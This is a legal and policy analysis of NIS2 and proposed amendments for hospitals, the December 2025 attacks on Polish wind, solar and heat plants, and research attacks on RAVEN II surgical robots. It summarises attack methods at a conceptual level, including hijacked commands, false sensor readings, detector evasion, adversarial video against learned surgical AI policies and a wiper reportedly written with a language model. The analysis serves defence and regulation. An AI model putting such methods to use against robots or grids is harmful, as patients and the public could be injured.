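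Nothing would change for hospitals at first, because no such rules exist for them. The proposal would require the Commission to assess regularly whether particular sectors need them, focusing on how far each sector operates across borders. Most hospitals treat patients from one country, so they might wait a long time. Cross-border projects such as Fit4MedRob would be an argument for acting sooner. Casarosa and Comandé suggest stricter harmonisation in particularly sensitive sectors.

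If the Commission wrote rules for hospitals, the small software company would benefit from having one set of requirements. States would probably have to give up extra demands on suppliers, such as those Slovakia makes. They could keep their own methods of supervision, because the ban covers only the content of the security measures. *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, an analysis by the international law firm Morrison Foerster, likewise notes that states would keep their flexibility on everything else.

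A ceiling on national rules can also make hospitals less safe. If the EU rules for hospitals did not mention surgical robots, a state might be unable to require hospitals to keep every robot on a separate network. It would have to persuade the Commission to change the rules for the whole EU, which could take years, and attackers could exploit the weakness in the meantime. Maximum harmonisation would therefore suit hospitals only if the common rules were detailed and the Commission updated them often.

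#### Lighter supervision for medium-sized hospitals

The amendment with the clearest effect on the hospital with 600 staff creates a new size class, the "small mid-cap". It covers companies that exceed the medium-sized limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Normally, only organisations above the small mid-cap limits would be essential entities.

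With 600 staff and a turnover of €90 million, the hospital would become an important entity. Its duties would stay the same, but the authority would act only on evidence of a possible violation, and national law would have to set the maximum fine at €7 million or more, instead of at least €10 million. The authority could also no longer seek a suspension of the hospital's services, including robotic surgery, under Article 32(5).

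Despite the change, a hospital of this size would remain essential if the state had named it as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, and states could also keep former NIS1 operators in the essential class (Article 3(1)(g)). It is less clear how the change would apply to publicly owned hospitals. NIS2 expressly disregards public ownership when measuring small and medium-sized enterprises, but the proposal contains no matching clause for small mid-caps. The proposal's phrase "exceed the ceilings" suggests that only the size figures count, though it would be better to say so explicitly.

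The new class would save money for about 22,500 companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Authorities could also spend more time on the largest organisations. However, the saving is risky for hospitals. A hospital with 600 staff can own the same model of surgical robot as one with 6,000, and ENISA still considers the health sector not mature enough. The HSE's missing compliance returns also show how long known weaknesses can persist without active supervision.

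#### Certificates and ransom payments

The proposal would allow organisations to obtain a European certificate for their "cyber posture", meaning the security of the organisation as a whole. Member states could require hospitals to have one. The authority could not carry out further security audits of a hospital on requirements the certificate covered, but it could still carry out inspections and security scans. The hospital would remain responsible for complying with the directive.

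A hospital could use one certificate to satisfy several authorities or partners, which would help in projects like Fit4MedRob. But the certificate would cover the hospital's policies and systems, not the robot's design, so a certified hospital could still own a robot whose controller accepts false commands. Morrison Foerster expects that certification may become the standard way to show compliance in some sectors, in which case inspectors might look less closely at individual machines.

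New rules on ransomware would give authorities better data. Any implementing act the Commission adopts on incident reports would have to include certain questions, such as how the attackers got in and what the victim did to limit the damage. After a significant ransomware incident, the CSIRT or the authority could also ask the victim whether it had received a ransom demand and whether it had paid, how much and to whom.

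Hospitals may be reluctant to answer. Morrison Foerster warns that a payment can breach sanctions or money-laundering rules if the attackers have links to a sanctioned country. The proposal is meant to reassure victims that reporting will not create additional duties under NIS2. A recital only calls on states to address other legal risks within the limits of their own law.

#### Which healthcare providers the law covers

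According to recital 3 of the proposal, member states have had difficulty interpreting which healthcare providers NIS2 covers. Clarifying this is meant to provide legal certainty and lower compliance costs, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. The new wording is in an annex, not the articles, and would amend the directive's lists of sectors.

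NIS2 currently takes its definition of a healthcare provider from Directive 2011/24/EU on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare, which includes anyone who legally provides healthcare in a member state. That directive does not apply to long-term care that helps people with everyday tasks, so a nursing home that employs nurses but mainly helps residents wash and eat is a difficult case. Whether the home has to secure its care robots under NIS2 depends on whether it counts as a healthcare provider.

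#### Objections and progress

The proposal would leave some problems unsolved. Hessel and Schneider note that it makes no adjustment for managed service providers, which suggests that the Commission means to keep covering companies that run computers for their own group. The IT company owned by five hospitals would therefore still have more detailed duties than its owners.

The Commission's choice of a directive for the amendments is also open to criticism. It wanted consistency with NIS2 and some flexibility for states. States would have 12 months to transpose the amendments, and the last two years give little reason to expect that all of them would meet the deadline. For financial companies, the EU chose a regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies without transposition. A regulation for hospitals would have avoided most of the delays in France, Ireland and Spain,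 though governments might have resisted giving up control over the security of their health services.

Parliament and the Council must each adopt a position before they can negotiate. Neither had done so when Morrison Foerster analysed the proposal in March 2026, and national governments were still working on it in May. Until the amendments are adopted and transposed, hospitals in Germany and Belgium must follow existing national law, and the hospital with 600 staff remains an essential entity. If the EU agreed on the text in mid-2027, the new rules would apply to hospitals in mid-2028 at the earliest, a few months before France's target for complying with the current rules.

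## The December 2025 attacks on Polish power and heat plants

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also tried to destroy data at a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant, and stopped a turbine at a smaller plant. No customer lost electricity or heat. The attackers demanded no ransom, and CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, likened the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026).

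The attackers in Poland targeted the controllers that run the plants' machines, whereas the HSE's radiotherapy machines stopped in 2021 because they had lost their network. The Polish case is therefore a more direct test of whether NIS2 protects cyber-physical systems.

### What the attackers damaged

An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as switches, valves and motors. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The most important were remote terminal units (RTUs), which report a substation's condition to the company that runs the local grid and carry out that company's commands.

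The attackers entered through internet-facing gateways that required only a password, and logged in to many of the devices behind them with factory-set passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto Hitachi remote terminal units (RTUs), causing the units to restart endlessly, and deleted the files on Mikronika RTUs. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

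The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day, although TVP Info reported that Krzysztof Gawkowski, the minister for digital affairs, said the clear aim was a blackout.

The large heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been stealing passwords and studying its industrial systems since the spring, though CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the December attackers. When the attackers launched a program to wipe the plant's computers, the plant's security software detected the program altering decoy files and blocked it, but it had already started on more than 100 machines. The HSE's antivirus program, by contrast, had only recorded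 the tools it detected.

The attackers seem to have chosen the manufacturer opportunistically, because criminals had already published its firewall settings on a forum. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the wiping script used there. The script overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this made it slower.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around 7 a.m., its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped. Contractors were working on the site, so the plant assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and decided to investigate. It took more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its findings in August in the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025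 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

The attackers reached the plant through a wind farm. Both had devices on a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. The network was separate from the internet, but the devices on it could connect to one another. One of the plant's devices still had its factory password and gave access to the plant's internal network. The attackers explored that network for a week, then switched several controllers to "stop" and locked them with a new password.

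The plant's staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. This kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took so long. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It found that many Polish organisations had set up their private mobile networks in the same way.

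### Who was responsible

CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those of the group Static Tundra. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links this group to the FSB, Russia's security service. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* says that the security companies ESET and Dragos suspect Sandworm, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska saw some resemblance to Sandworm's earlier tools but considered it too slight to determine who was responsible.

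An operator's duties under NIS2 do not depend on which group was responsible for an attack. But the likelihood of an attack affects which measures are proportionate, and a state may attack a wind farm even if criminals would not expect its operator to pay a ransom. The methods used at the farms were fairly basic, so a small operator could have stopped some of them even without the budget to resist a foreign intelligence service.

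### Why remote controllers are hard to protect

A wind farm may run for 25 years, and its owner has little reason to replace a controller that works. Some of the Hitachi RTUs ran software released before the manufacturer added a check that updates are genuine, while others had the check but nobody had switched it on.

Substations like these usually have no staff on site, so engineers need remote access. The same contractor may look after many sites, and CERT Polska has information that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across them. An attacker who learns one password can then enter dozens of substations. The lack of staff on site also slows repairs. The attackers gave some devices unreachable network addresses, so a technician might have to visit each site to fix them.

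The owner may be an investment company that employs no engineers and relies on contractors, including for security. The Polish government's cybersecurity commissioner reported in the annual *Sprawozdanie Pełnomocnika Rządu do Spraw Cyberbezpieczeństwa za 2025 rok* (2026) that attackers increasingly targeted such contractors because well-protected operators had become harder to attack directly.

### What Polish law required that day

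Poland had not yet transposed NIS2, although the Commission had sent it a formal warning a year earlier. The attack came between two meetings of the parliamentary committee considering the transposition bill, which the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026) dates to 17 December and 8 January.

The law in force was therefore *Ustawa 5 lipca 2018* (2018), which had implemented NIS1. Under Article 5, a company had duties as an operator of essential services only after an authority had issued a decision naming it as one. Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów z dnia 11 września 2018 r* (2018) set the thresholds. For an electricity producer, the main ones were an installed capacity of 120 MW or 0.4 per cent of national output. For a heat producer, they included 15,000 users and a thermal capacity of 50 MW.

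The large heat and power plant was far above the threshold for users, and the smaller one probably exceeded it too. Most of the farms were probably too small, unless they belonged to a large energy company. If the wind farm through which the attackers reached the smaller plant was too small, it had no duty under the act to change any passwords, even if the plant was an operator.

### Whether NIS2 covers a small solar operator

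NIS2 clearly covers the equipment, because an RTU, like a surgical robot, is a network and information system under Article 6(1)(b). Annex I lists electricity producers and currently sets no minimum capacity for them. The company's size makes it less clear whether the directive applies to it.

A company with three employees and a 20 MW solar farm would normally be outside NIS2, although its farm could supply thousands of homes. If each megawatt produces 960 megawatt-hours a year and the company sells them at €80 each, its turnover is about €1.5 million. At that output and price, a farm would need a capacity of about 130 MW to reach the €10 million turnover limit for small enterprises.

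A company in a group generally has to add the group's figures to its own, as DLA Piper's *Self-generated power and NIS2 compliance* (2026) points out, and this could bring the solar farm within the directive. However, recital 16 lets states take account of a company's independence from its group. Poland did so in the act that finally transposed NIS2, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa oraz niektórych innych ustaw* (2026). Read literally, the act exempts a company that reaches the size limit only through its group if either its information system is independent of the group's or it does not provide services jointly with the group.

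Investors often put each farm in a separate company. Someone who owns 30 farms could therefore own 30 exempt companies, even if one contractor has set the same password at every site. The Polish authorities can still individually designate a company of any size, but they would first have to notice the problem.

The manufacturer's position depends on what it makes, because Annex II covers only some branches of manufacturing, such as machinery, electronics and vehicles.

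### Which measures would have helped

For companies within its scope, the ten measures in Article 21(2) cover most of the weaknesses that CERT Polska found.

| Weakness | Relevant measure |
|---|---|
| Factory passwords on controllers | Basic cyber hygiene (g) and access control (i) |
| Remote access with only a password | Multi-factor authentication (j) |
| Gateways with known flaws, some left unrepaired for long periods | Secure maintenance and handling of vulnerabilities (e) |
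| No check that new controller software was genuine | Secure maintenance (e) |
| Open connections between devices on the private mobile network | Risk analysis (a) and supply chain security (d) |
| An attack mistaken for a contractor's error | Incident handling (b) |

Evidence from some farms directly suggests that changing the default passwords would have helped. At these farms, the password had been changed on the computer that displayed the substation's condition. The attackers tried to guess the new one, failed, and left the computer undamaged. In an alert reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA advised operators to change default passwords immediately and to require their suppliers to do so in future.

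Even if the farms had switched on the software check, attackers could have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed only in a later version. Operators have to wait for the manufacturer to write such a fix before they can install it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings, but its main duties apply only from December 2027 and will do little for controllers already in substations.

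The private mobile network exposed a different gap. The grid company required a restricted type of link for its own communications with substations, which made it harder to attack the company from a farm, but it set no requirements for the management interface of the farm's mobile router. Grid companies are listed in Annex I of NIS2 and are usually large, so they must manage risks like this one. They could also make security a condition of connecting to the network, which would cover small farms that have no duties of their own. PwC recommended a similar condition for the HSE's network.

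#### Reporting the incidents

The farms lost contact with the grid company, but electricity continued to flow. Under Article 23(3) of NIS2, the attack would probably still be a significant incident for a farm within the directive's scope, because the attackers could have stopped the farm's generation.

It is less clear whether the smaller heating plant had to report. Accidents count as incidents too, so its mistake about the cause would not have excused it. But if the plant believed that an engineer had briefly stopped a turbine by accident, and no customer had noticed, it could reasonably have decided that the disruption was not severe. CERT Polska learned of the attack because the plant reported it anyway, and now encourages organisations to report unexplained failures. According to the government's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), current Polish rules give essential and important entities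 72 hours from detection to report a serious incident to the response team for their sector. That is too little time to complete an investigation like CERT Polska's, so operators will often have to report before they know the cause.

### The proposed 1 MW threshold

NIS2 sets no minimum capacity for electricity producers. On a literal reading, a furniture factory with 80 employees and solar panels on its roof is therefore an important entity in the energy sector, because it generates electricity and is medium-sized. Hessel and Schneider call it particularly controversial whether small solar installations can have this effect.

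The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) would amend the directive to exclude "producers whose total generation capacity does not exceed 1 MW". Capacity is added up across all of a producer's sites. A supermarket chain with 150 kW of solar panels on each of five shops has 750 kW and would be excluded, but with ten such shops it would have 1.5 MW and remain covered. The size rule would still apply, so the threshold could only remove companies from the directive.

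The case for the threshold is strong for companies like the furniture factory. If its panels fail, the factory buys more electricity, with no noticeable effect on the grid. Without the threshold, the factory has to register, train its board and take all ten measures because of a few panels. Belgium's cybersecurity authority already accepts that the directive was not aimed at companies that generate power mainly for themselves, and takes a lighter approach to them, according to DLA Piper. In *The European Commission's new cybersecurity package*, the law firm Eubelius considers the threshold consistent with that view. The threshold would also give companies in every country the same rule, so they would not have to rely on a national authority's leniency.

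Small installations can still matter if many are attacked at once. Europe's grid can withstand a sudden loss of about 3 GW, according to the solar industry publication PV Tech. The slides *NCCS Gap Analysis* (2025) put the combined peak capacity of home solar systems in Europe and the UK at more than 75 GW. On a sunny day, an attacker who could switch off 4 per cent of that capacity at once, or 300,000 homes with 10 kW of panels each, might therefore cause a widespread blackout. Breaking into each system separately would be impractical, but the security specialist Sadot told PV Tech that some manufacturers of inverters, the devices that convert solar power for the grid, control millions of systems from a single centre.

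This risk is serious, but keeping small producers in NIS2 would do little to reduce it. The size rule already excludes households, and a factory cannot secure the control centre of the company that made its inverters. It would be better to regulate whoever can switch off many systems at once. NIS2 already covers medium-sized and large companies that pool the output of small producers. For solar power in general, the industry association SolarPower Europe wants mandatory security controls and limits on remote access from outside the EU (*European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

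The threshold would probably have made no difference to the Polish attacks, because the farms connected to the grid at 110 kilovolts, and farms that do so normally have a capacity well above 1 MW. The size rule leaves a larger gap, because the 20 MW solar farm with three employees would stay outside the directive, even though the European Commission reasons in recital 4 of its proposal that capacity above 1 MW can matter to the grid "on its own". For electricity producers, capacity would be a better test than the number of staff. A middle course would give small companies with large farms a few basic duties, such as changing default passwords and protecting remote access, without the full set of ten measures.

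### What carries over to hospitals

Hospitals share many of the weaknesses found in Poland. They keep expensive machines for years, let manufacturers maintain them remotely and may leave factory passwords in place. Like the heating plant, a hospital could mistake an attack for a technical fault. If an infusion pump stops without explanation, a technician may reset it and return it to the ward, erasing the only evidence. A hospital with a spare pump could set the first one aside for examination. Doing the same with a surgical robot would be harder because the hospital is unlikely to have a spare.

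A failure in a surgical robot has very different consequences from one at a wind farm or heating plant. Wind turbines can generate for hours without instructions from the grid company, and power from one farm can replace power from another. At the heating plant, staff could leave the turbine idle while they reloaded its controllers. A surgeon whose robot stops during an operation cannot wait for a technician to restore a backup, and has to continue by hand or find another way to make the patient safe. A false movement may injure the patient before anyone can stop the robot.

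## A surgical robot hijacked over its network

The best evidence of what an attacker could do to a surgical robot comes from experiments on the RAVEN II, a two-armed, open-source robot that universities use for research. Researchers can attack it without endangering a patient or asking a manufacturer's permission. When the first experiments appeared, the University of Washington, whose engineers had developed the robot, pointed out that it was not in clinical use and that the American regulator, the FDA, had not approved it. A commercial robot may have defences that the RAVEN II lacked.

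### Interfering with the surgeon's commands

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, placed a computer between the surgeon's console and the robot and used it to delay, drop, alter and forge messages. They were considering remote surgery in disaster areas or on battlefields, where commands would cross public or wireless networks. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), their work provided the first empirical evidence of cyberattacks on remote-controlled surgical robots.

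Twenty engineering and computer science students operated the robot in place of a surgeon. They used it to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a simplified version of a standard surgical training exercise. Earlier research had found that, with practice, students do about as well as surgeons at such simple tasks.

Delays alone made the robot much harder to use. The study lists times for three participants, who needed 46 seconds on average without interference. When the attackers held back messages for random periods of up to 0.7 seconds, the average rose to about 310 seconds. Bonaci and colleagues call this a fivefold increase, but their figures give an increase closer to sevenfold. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, though each took at least twice as long under every kind of delay. The robot was also difficult to use when just over half of the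 messages were lost, and almost unusable when 90 per cent were.

People coped better with altered commands. Even when the attack completely inverted the movements of the robot's arms, participants adjusted within about a second and a half and finished the task. One of the five who rated these attacks apparently noticed nothing. Random mixtures of changes caused more trouble, leading participants to drop blocks, move the arms out of the permitted area or set off the emergency stop. Dropping a block does no harm, but in surgery an instrument that moved the wrong way for a second and a half could injure the patient.

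In the most serious attack, the researchers took complete control of the robot. After intercepting a single message, they could operate it with their own commands, and from then on it ignored the surgeon's. They also exploited a safety feature that stops the RAVEN II if it receives a command to move too fast or too far. One false command was enough to halt the robot, and by repeating the command, they could prevent anyone from restarting it.

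The takeover worked because the robot accepted valid messages from any source. Bonaci and colleagues consider this almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix. They recommend that robots on public networks at least authenticate every message, which means checking who sent it. In their tests, encrypting the data put no noticeable extra load on the processor and used about 3 megabytes of memory. They doubted that a robot could encrypt its video quickly enough, but ten years later an international conference of remote surgery specialists strongly recommended end-to-end encryption for all data, including video (*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*). An attacker on the route can still delay or discard encrypted messages, so a hospital would also need a reliable connection and a surgeon at the patient's side.

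### Altering commands inside the robot

Bonaci's team thought attackers were less likely to get into the robot or the console, because staff would guard both. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues disagreed in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), citing real intrusions into hospital networks, including one through a blood gas analyser. The HSE attack in Ireland later supported their view, since the intruders spent days inside hospital networks before anyone stopped them.

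The experiment started with an attacker's malicious software already installed on the robot's control computer. The RAVEN II's own software compares each motor command with fixed safety limits and then sends it to the motors. The malicious software changed the command after this check. It waited until the operator pressed the pedal that releases the brakes, because the instruments may then be inside a patient.

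The researchers tried the attack in a simulator and then on the robot. The arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, the robot went into emergency stop, and in a few cases its cables broke. In a patient, such a jump could tear or perforate tissue. Encrypting the link to the surgeon's console would not have helped, because the false commands originated inside the robot. The robot's normal control loop corrected small errors that lasted only a few milliseconds, so an attacker would have to keep altering commands to have an effect.

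Alemzadeh and colleagues also built a detector that uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict where each motor command would move the arm, and can stop the robot before the motors respond. They set it to detect jumps of more than 1 millimetre within 1 or 2 milliseconds, which surgeons had told them were unsafe. The prediction took about a hundredth of a millisecond, well within the robot's one-millisecond control cycle. They compared the detector with the robot's own safety checks in 3,286 simulated runs.

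| Attack | Method | Overall accuracy | Attacks detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered surgeon's commands | New detector | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Altered surgeon's commands | Robot's own checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Altered motor commands | New detector | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Altered motor commands | Robot's own checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The detector's average accuracy of 90 per cent is only slightly better than that of the existing checks. Its main advantages are that it misses far fewer attacks and reacts before the arm has moved. However, it raises a false alarm in about one harmless run in eight. If a false alarm stops the robot during an operation, the surgeon loses the use of it, as in an attack.

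### Small movements, false readings and clinical robots

More recent work concerns attacks that are harder to notice. The 2016 detector checks commands sent to the motors, so it cannot detect false readings from the robot's sensors. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied attacks on both commands and sensor readings. They added false values to recordings of the robot's normal movements and measured how small a deviation a detector could find, taking 1 millimetre as the most that surgery can tolerate.

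The detector caught sudden changes much more easily than gradual ones. In one test, it only had to rate altered data as more suspicious than clean data nine times out of ten. It managed this for a sudden false reading equivalent to 0.14 millimetres at the tip of the instrument. When the attack spread the change over about a quarter of a second, the detector met that standard only once the deviation reached 1.3 millimetres, which is more than the tolerance.

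Even these results overstate how well the detector would work in an operating theatre. It makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. When Zhang and colleagues capped the false alarm rate, they found no size of false reading that the detector could reliably catch. Very slow changes are even harder to detect because they resemble ordinary wear. One of the robot's joints drifted by 0.8 degrees over six hours as its cables stretched, without any attack. A separate hourly check against an external sensor could detect suspicious drift, but an attacker who understood how the cables behave could evade it.

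A human surgeon may see that an instrument is in the wrong place even if the readings look normal. A robot operating on its own would lack this safeguard and might move the instrument to correct an error that did not exist. Some researchers are already training machine-learning models to perform parts of an operation under a surgeon's supervision. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered the video fed to such models. In 620 laboratory trials on artificial tissue, the success rate fell by 61 per cent on average. These models are not in clinical use, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had inside knowledge of them.

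None of these studies reports an attack on a robot during an operation on a patient, even though surgeons had performed more than 20 million procedures with da Vinci robots, the most common type, by the end of 2025, according to Jin and colleagues. However, an attack could be mistaken for a malfunction. Accidental faults in surgical robots have already torn tissue and caused bleeding, and a hospital that finds a plausible mechanical cause may not look for an intruder.

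The surgeons Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty*, consider it extremely unlikely that a cyberattack would directly alter an operation. They discuss a recent attack on Stryker, an American manufacturer of surgical robots. On 11 March 2026, attackers used a legitimate device management program to wipe the company's internal systems, which disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers, as Stryker (2026) explained in a letter five days later. A group linked to Iran claimed responsibility (Bloomberg Law, *Stryker Shipping Still Down in Attack Claimed by Pro-Iran Group*, 2026).

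Stryker's robot for joint replacements, which has no network connection, was unaffected. Staff load the plan for each operation from an encrypted USB drive. Some patients still had to wait for surgery because their personalised implants did not arrive on time, according to the company's *A Message To Our Customers* (2026). Isolating a robot from the network protects its movements, but not the supply of parts needed for surgery.

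### Six kinds of adversarial failure

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja divide the ways an attacker can make a surgical robot fail into six categories. For each category, the table adds an example and the property in Article 6(6) of NIS2 that would be lost.

| Failure | Example | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of commands | Malicious software changes a motor command and the arm jumps | Integrity |
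| Subversion of control | An intruder on the network sends commands in the surgeon's place | Authenticity, and availability for the surgeon |
| Reprogramming | An attacker changes the software so that the arm moves twice as far as it should | Integrity |
| Theft of trade secrets | A rival records a surgeon's commands over many operations to copy the technique | Confidentiality |
| Poisoning of the feedback loop | The surgeon sees an old camera picture and cuts in the wrong place | Integrity |
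| Software vulnerability | The console runs an operating system with a known flaw | None until someone exploits it |

The RAVEN II experiments demonstrated the first two. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja had no practical example of a reprogrammed surgical robot, but an attacker with enough access to alter commands might well be able to alter the software too. Poisoned feedback is especially dangerous because a surgeon who responds to it skillfully can still harm the patient. Bonaci's team warned of such feedback but did not report testing it.

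The last category, an unrepaired flaw, is a weakness rather than a failure. It is not yet an incident under NIS2, because it has not compromised any data or service. The hospital still has to deal with it under Article 21(2)(e), which covers vulnerability handling.

An attacker may be able to disrupt the robot without touching it. In an example from the same study, someone takes over an internet-connected light bulb and subtly changes the lighting in the operating theatre, so that the robot's image recognition fails. The robot's network would be untouched, but the bulb has executed a false command, which is an incident in one of the hospital's systems. Since NIS2 covers all the systems a hospital uses, its duties extend to the bulb.

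The study also leaves out injury-causing attacks by disgruntled employees, assuming that they would not intend to hurt anyone. This seems too generous for a hospital's risk analysis, because an insider was one of the two ways Alemzadeh's team expected malicious software to reach the robot.

### Whether the hospital must protect the robot

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja wrote in 2022 that NIS1 covered the operators of surgical robots, but this was true only if the state had designated the hospital as an operator of essential services. NIS2 supports their conclusion much more strongly. It automatically covers hospitals of at least medium size, and Article 21(1) requires them to protect the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". A surgical robot is a network and information system under Article 6(1)(b), and the hospital uses it to provide a service.

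Because of the word "use", the same duty applies to a robot the hospital leases rather than owns. It also applies to a robot without any network connection, like Stryker's, so the hospital has to control who can plug in a USB drive.

Remote surgery is more complicated because two hospitals use the same robot. In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a private telecommunications line. If the operation were repeated today under a national law implementing NIS2, the hospital in Strasbourg would have to manage the risks of the connection. The law would be hard to apply to the hospital in New York, which has no establishment in the EU, so the French hospital would need a contract requiring that hospital to secure the surgeon's console. It would be sensible for the contract to also require the two sites to tell each other immediately of any security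 incident, as the 2025 conference on remote surgery recommended.

The hospital could defend against the network attacks in the 2015 experiment by monitoring the connection for a second stream of commands and refusing to buy a robot that does not authenticate commands. It could do less about the 2016 attack, because only the manufacturer can close the gap between the safety check and the motors.

Reporting would also be difficult. The surgeon would notice a takeover but might not know its cause. If false readings moved an instrument slightly off course and the error looked like the effect of a stretched cable, the hospital might never become aware of an attack, and the 24-hour deadline for an early warning would then never start.

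### Whether NIS2 binds the manufacturer

Medical device manufacturers have their own duties under NIS2 if they are large enough. Annex II lists them as a general category, which normally makes them important rather than essential entities, however large they are. Annex I covers only those whose devices the EU considers critical in a public health emergency, and these are more likely to make ventilators than surgical robots. As a result, a hospital with 600 staff normally faces stricter supervision than the multinational that built its robot.

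What the manufacturer has to protect is less clear. On a narrow reading, its duty covers only its own systems. The wording of Article 21(1) supports this reading, because the hospital, not the manufacturer, uses the robot after it is sold. The attack on Stryker shows that even this narrow duty would be valuable. It would require a manufacturer to restrict who can wipe its computers and to plan how to keep delivering implants if they are wiped.

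On a broader reading, the duty includes the security of the products. Biasin and Kamenjašević (2022), in *Cybersecurity of medical devices*, seem to take this view in their analysis of the Commission's original proposal for NIS2. They list medical devices as the product the proposal covers and expect manufacturers to report attacks on devices under both NIS2 and the MDR. In one of their examples, taken from EU guidance, someone guesses the weak password of the service account on a warming device for premature babies and copies patient data to a USB drive. No baby is harmed, so the MDR's duty to report serious incidents does not apply, but they think the manufacturer would have to report the breach under NIS2.

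The narrow reading fits the final text better, though the broader one has some support. Article 21(2)(e) mentions security in the development of systems, and only the manufacturer can correct a password built into its product. But that provision can refer to systems that the manufacturer develops for its own use. The warming device is part of the hospital's systems, so the hospital would have to report the breach if it was significant. The EU also has a separate law on the safety of medical devices, and it would be strange to regulate their design again through a directive that hardly mentions it.

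The two readings overlap when the manufacturer stays connected to the robot. Suppose it maintains 300 robots through one server, and an attacker uses that server to send them a malicious update. The manufacturer uses the server to provide its service, so it has to protect the server on either reading. The broad reading would also require it to design the robots to reject the malicious update. On the narrow reading, that requirement has to come from the MDR.

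Biasin and Kamenjašević also criticised the proposal for letting other EU laws apply instead if their requirements were "at least equivalent", without explaining what counted as equivalent. The final directive is clearer. Under Article 4(2), another law's incident-reporting rules are equivalent only if, among other things, they give the CSIRTs or other NIS2 authorities immediate access to the reports. Reports under the MDR go to health authorities with no guarantee of this access, so they probably do not replace reports under NIS2.

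### What the Medical Devices Regulation adds

The MDR is the main law on the robot's own security, since the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja remark that it does not literally mention security, but this is true only of its main articles. Annex I, which sets out the requirements for a device's safety and performance, is more explicit:

- Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account risk management, "including information security".
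- Section 17.4 requires them to set minimum requirements for the hardware, network and security measures that the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access.
- Section 18.8 requires them to design devices to "protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access" that could stop them working as intended.

A commercial robot that accepted commands from anyone, as the RAVEN II did in 2015, would almost certainly breach section 18.8, because authentication was cheap and well established even then. The gap that Alemzadeh's team exploited is a harder case, because a manufacturer could argue that a detector that raised false alarms in one run out of eight would create as much danger as it removed. No adequate detector yet exists for the slow changes that Zhang's team studied, so the state of the art can hardly require one.

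Section 17.4 can also move work from the manufacturer to the hospital. If the instructions say that the robot needs an isolated network, the hospital has to provide one, and could struggle to defend itself under NIS2 if it did not. This is reasonable if isolation is an extra layer of protection, but less so if the manufacturer uses the instructions to avoid fixing a robot that is unsafe on any ordinary network. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja similarly criticise the section for letting the manufacturer decide the minimum requirements.

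#### Guidance and enforcement

The annex leaves much of the detail to MDCG 2019-16, a guidance document from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities are represented. The document explains how manufacturers should assess and control security risks throughout a device's life, and treats a security risk that could injure a patient as a safety risk. This matters because the MDR generally refers to hazards and faults without distinguishing those an attacker might have caused. As Biasin, Kamenjašević and Rosager Ludvigsen (2022) point out in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, the guidance is not binding. An authority can use it to interpret Annex I, but would have to base any order on the regulation itself.

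Under the MDR, device authorities can inspect a manufacturer without warning (Article 93), investigate a device that may present an unacceptable risk (Article 94), and restrict, withdraw or recall the device if the manufacturer does not correct the problem (Article 95). An NIS2 authority can tell one hospital to secure its robot, whereas a device authority can have the same fault corrected in every hospital in its country. However, the MDR does not require device authorities to employ anyone who understands cybersecurity. Without such staff, they would have to rely largely on the manufacturer's documents.

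#### Reports of serious incidents

Under the MDR's vigilance system, manufacturers must report serious incidents, including events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A manufacturer could therefore have to report the near miss in which a surgeon stops a hijacked arm in time.

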